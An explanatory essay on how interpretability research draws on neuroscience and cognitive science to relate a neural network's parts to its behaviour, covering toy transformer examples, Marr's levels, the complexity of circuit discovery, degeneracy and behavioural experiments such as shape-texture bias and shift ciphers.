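# Relating the internal structure of large neural networks to their behaviour with methods from neuroscience and cognitive science

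## What does it mean to explain a network's behaviour by its parts?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers write the arithmetic, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it, adjusting them little by little until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude contain billions of these numbers. Someone with a copy of such a model can look up every number and still not know which ones enable it to name the capital of France. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that works on this problem. Many of its methods come from neuroscience and cognitive science, where researchers have faced the same problem with brains and minds for far longer.

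### The parts of a network

Most of the numbers that training adjusts are *weights*. A *neuron*, or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs a single number, its *activation*. In a common design, the neuron outputs zero if the total is negative. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a *layer*, and the list of their activations is a vector.

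Modern language models are transformers, a design that *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes step by step. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and replaces each token with a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information from one token to another. It contains several *attention heads* that run in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it and copies information from them in those proportions. For example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sports and animals and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The *feed-forward layer* (or MLP layer), which contains the neurons, then processes each token's vector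 separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every later layer takes as input.

A toy transformer with a single block illustrates all of this on the phrase "not good". Let each word's vector hold three numbers: whether the word is "good", whether "not" comes just before it, and a verdict, positive for praise and negative for criticism. At the word "good", the residual stream starts as (1, 0, 0). The one attention head attends only to the preceding word and, if that word is "not", adds 1 to the second number, giving (1, 1, 0). The feed-forward layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 has a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the second, so its activation is 1. Neuron 2 has a weight of 1 on both and a constant of −1, so its activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The layer multiplies neuron 1's activation by 1 and neuron 2's by −2, then adds the sum,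 1 − 2 = −1, to the third number. The residual stream ends as (1, 1, −1), a negative verdict. Without the "not", neuron 2's activation is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the verdict is 1. In a real model, the vectors hold thousands of numbers, with no labels for what each one represents.

### What an answer has to contain

A behaviour is a regular relation between a class of inputs and their outputs, such as the way the toy network reverses its verdict after "not". It is broader than a single output and narrower than everything a model does. Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that an explanation concerns a particular phenomenon rather than an object or a system, so "explaining the brain" can only be shorthand for explaining the many things brains do.

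Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue for defining the phenomenon more precisely, and use factual recall as an example. They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as France, capital, Paris, within a fixed domain such as political geography. Factual recall is then the capacity to take a triple with its attribute missing and return a completion that belongs to the domain. This precision matters because different capacities can produce the same behaviour. For example, a network may separate photographs of animals from photographs of objects because it has formed an abstract category of animals, or because the animals in its training pictures often had similar backgrounds.

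We can now ask exactly which parts of the network produce which behaviour, what those parts do, and what we should observe if the answer is right. Vilas and colleagues criticize many studies for answering only the first part of this question. These studies find neurons or layers whose alteration changes the behaviour, but don't describe what those parts do or how they work together. One problem with this appeared in research on factual recall, where locating the layers that carry a fact turned out to be a poor guide to where one could successfully edit it.

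The toy network shows how we can correctly find where a computation happens without learning how it works. We can compare this network, Network A, with a Network B that differs only in its feed-forward layer. In B, neuron 1 has weights of 1 and −1, neuron 2 is the same as in A, and the layer adds neuron 1's activation minus neuron 2's to the verdict.

| Word | Neuron 1 in A | Neuron 1 in B | Neuron 2 in both | Verdict in both | A with neuron 2 off | B with neuron 2 off |
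|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "good" after "not" | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| any other word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically on every input. Neuron 2 also has the same activation in both, and switching it off stops both from classifying "not good" correctly. But Network A scores the word first and then subtracts a correction, while Network B has a separate neuron for each case. Someone who understands these mechanisms can predict that, without neuron 2, A will classify "not good" as praise and B will give no verdict. Knowing only that neuron 2 matters for negation, which is true of both networks, isn't enough to predict either result.

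Vilas and colleagues therefore ask for what philosophers of science call severe tests. Researchers should consider how likely their method is to show that a proposed mechanism is wrong if it is wrong. In the toy case, checking what the verdict changes to is a much better test than checking only whether it changes, which is a weak one.

### Marr's three levels

Networks A and B do the same thing in different ways, and cognitive scientists have standard terms for this. David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers the steps and representations it uses. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

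Marr's example was a cash register. It adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that the order in which items reach the till should not change the total. One register may add decimal digits from the right and carry, while another works in binary. The parts may be gears or transistors. Someone could catalogue every gear without noticing that the machine adds, or know that it adds without being able to say which broken tooth would make it drop a carry.

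We seem to have descriptions of large language models at all three levels of this scheme, but nobody can predict a model's capabilities from them. Keller and Eisenmann observe that we understand the hardware very well, that the software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and that people wrote the training objective themselves. But the software is the same for every transformer of a given design, whether or not the model can recall capitals. The descriptions leave out the procedure that training has built into the weights, which researchers have to discover much as they would in an animal.

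Several groups have since proposed organising interpretability research by Marr's levels, so that studies of behaviour, algorithms and individual neurons can inform one another. Ku and colleagues match computational modelling to the top level, the experiments of cognitive psychology to the algorithm, and neuroscience to the parts. Marr's levels are more than forty years old, which is typical of what AI borrows from neuroscience. Renato Duarte's citation analysis for The Transmitter, *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), suggests that much of it consists of classical concepts.

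Vilas and colleagues add a fourth level between algorithm and implementation, for *primitives*, the basic operations out of which a system composes its algorithms. Their treatment of factual recall shows what a complete answer might look like:

- The computational problem is to complete the triple (France, capital, ?).
- A candidate algorithm raises the scores of attributes that go with the subject, of attributes that go with the relation, and of attributes that go with the two together, then combines the scores and outputs the highest.
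- A candidate primitive for the raising step is a key–value memory, a set of paired vectors in which the "key" detects a pattern in the input and the "value" supplies the information associated with it.
- The candidate parts are feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

This leads to a testable prediction. Some vectors in such a layer's first table of weights should respond strongly to the subject's tokens, and their partners in the second table should promote attributes of that subject. An untrained network should not show this pattern.

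The case for working on several levels rests partly on history. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits lie, but according to Vilas and colleagues, they understood what each structure does only after someone proposed the steps that processing speech requires. Some interpretability researchers prefer to start from the smallest parts and work upwards without prior theory. Vilas and colleagues reply that choosing which parts to record and which inputs to try already involves unstated theory. They also point to the projects that mapped the brain's wiring in the hope that explanations of cognition would follow, a hope that was largely disappointed. Starting from theory carries a risk too, because a researcher who begins with a neat algorithm may find signs of it in a network that does something else. Marr's levels remove neither risk, and are most useful for checking what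 a study has left out.

### Circuits or populations

A researcher who has distinguished the levels must still decide what to count as a part. Neuroscientists have two broad answers. The circuit view, or Sherringtonian view, explains behaviour by particular neurons and the connections between them, much as Charles Sherrington explained reflexes in the early twentieth century. The population view, or Hopfieldian view, is named after the physicist John Hopfield. It treats the activity of many neurons as one point in a space with an axis for each neuron, and explains behaviour by where the point lies and how it moves.

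Both the circuit account and the population account can be applied to a much-studied experiment in which monkeys watch a cloud of flickering dots and indicate with an eye movement which way most of them drift. On the circuit account, neurons in a visual area respond to motion in a given direction and send signals to neurons in the parietal cortex, which sum the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many of the parietal neurons do not individually sum the evidence, although their combined activity does. On the population account, the decision is the movement of the whole population's activity along one line in the space of possible activity patterns, and a single neuron matters only as a contributor to that activity.

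The circuit and population views overlap, but they differ over what an explanation may leave out. A population account should still hold if researchers record a different sample of neurons from the same area, whereas a circuit account is about specific neurons. Supporters of the circuit view accept that groups of neurons can carry information jointly, provided each neuron has a definite role. Supporters of the population view accept that some neurons respond to only one thing, but regard this as a by-product of how the population is organised. The abstract of the CCN conference session *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023) attributes the rise of the population view to equipment that records many cells at once and to the many cognitive phenomena that single-cell accounts had failed to explain.

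Both views have followers among researchers who study artificial networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies the circuit view to these networks, claiming that one can find meaningful algorithms in the weights by studying the connections between neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. Researchers closer to the population view look for *directions*, weighted combinations of many activations that they treat as one quantity. In Network B, the sum of the two neurons' activations is a small example of a direction. It is 1 whenever the word is "good" and 0 otherwise, although neither neuron alone indicates whether the word is "good", since each is active in only one of the two cases.

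In artificial networks, researchers can at least test this choice by training the same design twice from different random starting weights and seeing which description carries over. A description of neuron 1 would not carry over from network A to network B, but one based on the quantity "is the word good?" would. Interpretability researchers usually want mechanisms that do not depend on the starting weights, which is a reason to take directions seriously. The wiring still matters, because A and B use that quantity differently.

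### What full access supplies

People who study brains can't run experiments of this kind. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by a researcher who works on artificial networks, lists the advantages of studying those networks instead. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return later to the same neurons, which have not changed. They have the strength of every connection as well as the wiring diagram. They can switch off any neuron, force it to any value or rewrite a single weight. Researchers in different places can study the same network, so they can all use a finding such as "unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars" (InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network).

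Two further items on the list apply mainly to image networks. Many neurons in these networks are copies of one another that respond to different parts of the picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. Researchers can also start from random noise and alter it until it strongly excites a chosen neuron. Whatever appears in the resulting image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, which helps researchers tell a detector of dogs' heads from a detector of fur.

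Not everyone has this access. Ku and colleagues point out that companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so outsiders can often study only behaviour. Even complete access does not amount to an explanation. Thompson notes that we know the exact mathematical function any given network implements, so our sense that there is more to learn must come from questions that writing out the function does not answer. One such question is why the verdict flips after "not".

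Researchers use three kinds of evidence to answer this question. They can record how activations change as the input changes. They can train a simple classifier, known as a *probe* or decoder, to predict some property of the input from the activations. Or they can intervene on the network, most simply with a *lesion* (or ablation), which switches off or replaces a part. In the toy case, recording neuron 2 gives the same result in Networks A and B, and a probe for the word "good" is perfectly accurate on both, but the lesion distinguishes them. With only two neurons, one could also tell the networks apart by reading the outgoing weights, which are −2 in one and −1 in the other.

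## Why does this get harder as networks grow?

A researcher can test a two-neuron network exhaustively by switching off one neuron, the other, or both, and reading the weights. This isn't possible with a large language model, partly because a larger network has more combinations of parts to test and more behaviours to explain. But some of the difficulty has little to do with size, since it already appears in a three-neuron circuit and in a worm with 302 neurons.

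### Counting the combinations

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose weights Meta has published, has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Suppose a computer can switch off any set of these neurons and check the effect on one prompt in a thousandth of a second. Testing every neuron separately would take under eight minutes.

That is enough only if the behaviour depends on single neurons. If two neurons can stand in for each other, switching off either one alone changes nothing, so the researcher has to test pairs. The 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B form about 10¹¹ pairs, which would take more than three years to test. The 1.6 × 10¹⁶ triples would take about half a million years. A network with twice as many neurons would have about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. The number of all possible sets of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B has about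 138,000 digits.

The search may still be feasible despite these large numbers. The number of routes across a road map also grows very rapidly with the size of the map, but navigation software finds the shortest one quickly because it can rule out most routes without examining them. Perhaps a similar shortcut exists for neural networks.

### Is there a shortcut?

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how much computation it takes to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, the type of network that makes up a transformer's feed-forward layers. Much of the analysis concerns *sufficient circuits*, which are sets of neurons that give the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are off.

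Network C illustrates the idea. It is Network A, the toy network from the previous section, with a third neuron that is an exact copy of neuron 2. We count an output as the same if the verdict does not switch between positive and negative.

| Neurons left on | Verdict on "good" | Verdict on "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −4 |
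| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are a sufficient circuit for both phrases. Neuron 2 alone is sufficient for "not good", but it does not classify "good". Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it has to match the network only on given inputs, and global if it has to match on every possible input.

Finding a local sufficient circuit below a given size has been proved to be NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it on the input, but no known method of finding one stays fast in every case as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The global version belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which they believe to be harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is hard in that version, because the circuit has to work on every input, and a network that takes 100 yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

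Keeping the network shallow or looking only for small circuits doesn't make the problem easier in general. Trying every set of *k* neurons out of *n* takes roughly *n* to the power *k* tests, and the proofs imply, under standard assumptions, that no method can keep that exponent fixed as *k* grows. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, as in the Llama example.

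Some more modest problems can be solved quickly. One is finding which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. Another is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable, though others may be superfluous. A simple way to find one for a given input is to keep switching off neurons, one at a time, until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. This takes at most 458,752 tests in Llama-3.1-8B. In Network C, the output for "not good" changes after neuron 3 and then neuron 2 are switched off. Switching neuron 2 back on leaves the circuit of neurons 1 and 2, in which neuron 2 is indispensable and neuron 1 is not needed. Switching neurons off in a different order can give a different circuit.

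Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which also remove one component at a time, succeed mainly at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why reported circuits often contain unnecessary parts, vary with the analysis settings, and fail on inputs outside the test set.

These worst-case results imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but we can't infer from them whether Llama is one of those networks. Training might produce networks with a structure that makes circuits easy to find, for example because many different circuits would do. Adolfi and colleagues think the mixed results of existing methods so far are evidence against this, but those results aren't decisive because the methods themselves may be poor. Local problems can also be translated into a standard logic problem for which programmers have built solvers that often work well in practice.

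### Many structures, one behaviour

Even an unlimited search would not always give a single answer. In Network C, neurons 1 and 2 explain the behaviour exactly as well as neurons 1 and 3. Biologists call it *degeneracy* when different structures do the same job.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied degeneracy in a circuit that controls rhythmic movements in the lobster's stomach. They built a computer model with three neurons, each standing for one or more real cells, and seven synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Each neuron had five or six versions, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to override the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

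Prinz and colleagues judged the circuits against recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst of activity, fell within the range seen in the animals. Of the circuits tested, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. They included all 150 combinations of neurons and every strength tested for six of the seven synapses, while the seventh had to be weak. Circuits with identical synapses also produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed. So one can't infer a circuit's wiring from its rhythm, or its rhythm from its synapses alone.

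Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important properties of this circuit also differ two- to sixfold between real animals. The animals cope well with large changes in temperature and acidity, but extreme changes make their rhythms break down and reveal the hidden differences. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains degeneracy by noting that a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has dimensions, which means that many different settings must lead to the same output.

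Artificial networks have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who tested every candidate explanation of networks small enough to make this possible. They found that many incompatible explanations fit the same network. Some described different algorithms, while others placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

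There are two possible causes, with different remedies. In *underspecification*, the data are too weak to distinguish between rival explanations, and it helps to allow only simple ones. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions. In Network C, switching off neuron 2 or neuron 3 alone leaves the verdict on "not good" negative, but switching off both makes it positive, so each neuron was a backup for the other.

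These problems also occur in tiny networks, so size can't be the root cause, but it does make them worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when the data can't single out one explanation, the chance of finding a false one that happens to fit increases with the number of candidates.

### What a complete wiring diagram leaves out

Even a complete map of a network's connections may not explain its behaviour. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a well-known example. It has 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses, and according to Scientific American, researchers published the first map of them in 1986. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite the worm as a case in which mapping every neuron and connection was not enough to explain how the nervous system produces behaviour.

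In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. They stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of the others, averaging over 113 genetically identical worms (The Transmitter, *Worms help untangle longstanding brain structure function mystery*). The signals differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through neuropeptides, chemicals that can travel outside the synapses. The measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on its anatomy did.

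Artificial networks avoid some of the problems researchers had with the worm. A trained network has no hidden chemical signals, and its file lists the strength of every connection, which the worm's map did not. But even a perfect atlas of the worm's signals would not explain how it decides where to crawl, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 1,500 times as many neurons in its feed-forward layers as the worm has.

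### Larger models do more

A large model can receive the same prompts as a small one but can do more with them. A set of test prompts that covers most of the small model's abilities will therefore miss more of the large model's.

Some behaviours don't exist in small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied one of these, answering multiple-choice questions, in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). To answer such a question, a model has to find the right answer and then output the letter next to it. On a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion parameters was right 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

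Earlier work of this kind had mostly used models hundreds of times smaller. To keep the search manageable, Lieberum and colleagues treated each attention head and each feed-forward layer as a single part, which left 5,120 heads and 80 layers. They calculated how much each part directly raised the score of the correct letter. 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the total increase. The team then ran Chinchilla on one question while giving these 45 parts the activations they had on another question with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question.

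It was harder to work out what the parts were doing. Some of the heads attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. The researchers suspected that these heads find the letter by its place in the list, such as second. They reduced the information the heads use for this to three directions without any loss of performance on ordinary questions. If those directions represented only the place in the list, they should have worked equally well when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, but they recovered only between a third and a half of the effect.

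The tools for locating a behaviour worked on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, but the explanation of the mechanism only partly held for questions other than those used to develop it. The study covered only six topics, all of which Chinchilla did well on, and did not examine how the model determines the correct answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried a different approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was selling at the time. They built a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features stand in for the feed-forward neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output.

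For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model then output "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin" that bypassed the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths like this for almost every prompt they studied.

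"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. This figure is rough because it depends on the choice of prompts and on what the researchers found satisfying. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They are built from a replacement model that doesn't fully reproduce the original, and they take the attention patterns as given without explaining them. The paper's most consistent finding was "massive complexity" even in simple contexts.

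Each graph is also specific to one prompt, whereas a behaviour covers a whole class of prompts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that analysing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours. At three hours per prompt, a thousand prompts would take one person almost a year and a half of full-time work. Anthropic suggested that AI assistance might help.

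Work from 2026 has not resolved these problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they divide the network, which parts they alter and how they measure success. Researchers do not yet know whether circuits made of features, like Anthropic's, are as ambiguous as circuits made of neurons and heads. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that methods for explaining language models remain far from their goal of accounting for everything the models do.

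The choice of prompts matters even when the results look good. The company Goodfire reported in 2026 that individual neurons in transformers are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. The forum writer testingthewaters responded in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), asking which texts Goodfire had used and proposing harder ones, including gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. On this view, the point of interpretability is to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text is weak evidence.

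### Larger models may share more

Explaining a model with ten times as many abilities does not necessarily take ten times as much work, because a larger model may use one mechanism for many of them.

Anthropic's work provides some evidence for this. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and the model answered in the language of the question. Anthropic also found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Lindsey and colleagues found that features involved in adding numbers are active in very different contexts that call for addition.

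If this pattern is general, someone who has explained how a large model finds opposites in English has also explained much of how it does so in French and Chinese. In a smaller model, they might have to study each language separately. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and sharing between languages may not extend to other abilities.

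## What can be learned from behaviour before looking inside?

Nobody can test every combination of parts in a large model, so researchers need a way to decide what to look for. One option is to study the behaviour first, by finding out which inputs produce it, which don't, and what errors come with it.

### Behaviour first or parts first?

Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, use this comparison to argue that researchers should study behaviour first. Studying a single ostrich feather is unlikely to lead someone to the idea of flight, but once they know that birds fly by flapping their wings, they can ask what feathers contribute.

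One example is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to turn this delay into a direction. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of detectors, and each detector responds only if both signals arrive together. The position of the active detector then indicates where the sound came from. Researchers looked for such paths and detectors in the owl's brain and largely confirmed the proposal. Gerbils, however, solve the same problem with a different algorithm. The behaviour therefore suggested a mechanism to look for, but could not show which animals used it.

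Krakauer and colleagues also describe what can go wrong without behavioural work. Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some researchers concluded that these neurons understand the other individual's intention, without running a separate experiment to check whether the monkey understood anything.

In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), the neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues for starting with the brain. Words such as "attention" and "greed" are much older than neuroscience, and the brain may not have a separate mechanism for each. If three brain areas become active during a test of greed, a critic can always say that the test measured selfishness or stinginess instead.

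Buzsáki saw researchers disagree about which behaviour accompanies theta oscillations, a rhythm in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. Some laboratories linked the rhythm to attention and others to voluntary movement. When experimenters tried to show that it also occurred in animals that were keeping still, critics replied that the animals were planning to move. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no accepted term for the behaviour that matched the rhythm. Buzsáki proposed recording many neurons at once and using their activity to develop a new vocabulary for behaviour.

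Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that hardly anyone would have measured the lengths of nerve fibres in an owl's brain without already suspecting what they were for. They add that psychologists go beyond everyday words. For example, language researchers have divided comprehension into units such as syllables, and many kinds of evidence support this division. This is a convincing case for starting with behaviour, but Buzsáki's warning still matters for language models, which people routinely describe with words made for humans, such as "planning" and "deception".

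### Controlled experiments on shape and texture

Psychophysics studies perception with controlled stimuli. These are often unnatural, because natural stimuli combine features that the researcher wants to separate. In an ordinary photograph, a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network depended on.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture. They tested four convolutional networks, a type of network designed for image recognition, which had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the four networks classified correctly, and combined the shapes of the objects with the textures. This produced 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. People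 saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. The networks classified the same images into the same categories. Across this and eight related experiments, 97 people made 48,560 choices.

The researchers then counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 96% of these cases, while the four networks chose it in 17% to 43%. For one network, ResNet-50, the share rose from 22% to 81% after retraining on images given the textures of randomly chosen paintings. The training data therefore explained much of the difference between this network and people.

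Many later models score much closer to people. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested image generators by using them to classify images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images.

| System | Shape answers as a share of all shape or texture answers |
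|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |
| ResNet-50 retrained on painted textures | 81% |
| Vision-language models (average) | 62% |
| Stable Diffusion (image generator) | 93% |
| Imagen (image generator) | 99% |

Gavrikov and colleagues could move the share of a vision language model's classifications based on shape between 49% and 72% just by rewording the prompt, so this share depends partly on the prompt. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still classify mainly by texture.

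But the test itself has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one which recognises 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks use all their labels instead of only the 16 categories, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, and most answers were neither. People also often disagreed about which texture an image contained.

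Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise other objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage, and people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose shapes. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture but kept the edges, ResNet-50 retained 80% of its accuracy. It retained 83% when they cut the images into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up smaller shapes, it retained only 28%, while people retained 76% and ConvNeXtV2, a newer network, retained 65%.

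These results are compatible with those from 2018, because Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue determines a network's answer when two conflict, while Burgert and colleagues tested which cue the network needs to stay accurate. The second test is more useful to someone about to look inside ResNet-50, because its result suggests looking for detectors of small shapes, such as ears and wheels. The result isn't conclusive, since shuffling also creates unnatural edges that may account for some of the lost accuracy.

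### Starting from the training task

Researchers can also predict a system's behaviour from the problem it evolved or was trained to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and retrieves them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends less on hidden food. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text, so they should do better when the task and the correct answer are common in such text, even when how common they are doesn't affect how hard the task is.

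One test of this used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The decoding procedure is the same for all 25 shifts, but most shift ciphers in Internet text use a shift of 1, 3 or 13. GPT-4 was given 100 sentences at each shift, told the shift and shown a worked example. It decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with all the remaining shifts.

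GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the correct answer was as a sequence of words. On a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. Its mistakes could be fluent. When each letter was shifted by 12 places, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A comparison of sorting tasks makes the explanation more convincing. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in Internet text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

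*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated many of these tests on o1, an early OpenAI model with additional training in reasoning. That model did much better than previous models but showed the same qualitative patterns. GPT-4 and o1 are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. McCoy and colleagues considered only next-word prediction, so a task analysis of a current model would have to add the later stages of training.

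The cipher results show why human labels can be a poor guide to a network's abilities. In GPT-4, "decoding shift ciphers" was not a single ability, though it seems like one because we would expect a person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 to manage a shift of 2. Someone looking for the model's cipher circuit might have searched for a general procedure that did not exist. He and colleagues suggest starting instead from the idea that the model produces words that are likely given its training data.

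### Using experiments designed for people

Psychologists have many experiments ready to use on language models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave the model classic tests of decision-making and reasoning. It did as well as people or better on many of them, but small changes to the wording could make its answers much worse.

One possible reason is that the training data included the classic problems and their answers, which appear in textbooks and on websites. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing new problems. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) uses shift ciphers because anyone can encode a new sentence. With a shift of 12, GPT-4o decoded or encoded at most 36% of ordinary text exactly right in any setting tested. But a model may still do well on new sentences because the cipher itself is common, as McCoy and colleagues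 found with a shift of 3.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used psychology experiments to train a language model rather than test it. They trained an existing model further to predict people's choices in 160 experiments, using more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. They presented the result, Centaur, as a model of human cognition, and it predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did.

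Critics dispute that description. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans, and that it proposes no mechanisms of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that only produces the same answers. Centaur's predictions are just as useful despite these objections, but the objections mean its accuracy isn't evidence that it works the way people do.

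When two systems behave alike on ordinary inputs, researchers can look for unusual inputs on which they differ. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes this approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Most models of vision read ordinary handwritten digits correctly, so researchers generate ambiguous digits that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then ask people which digit they see. People's answers can rule out some models, but this method would not have distinguished Networks A and B, which give the same verdict on every input.

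### Behaviour in ordinary use

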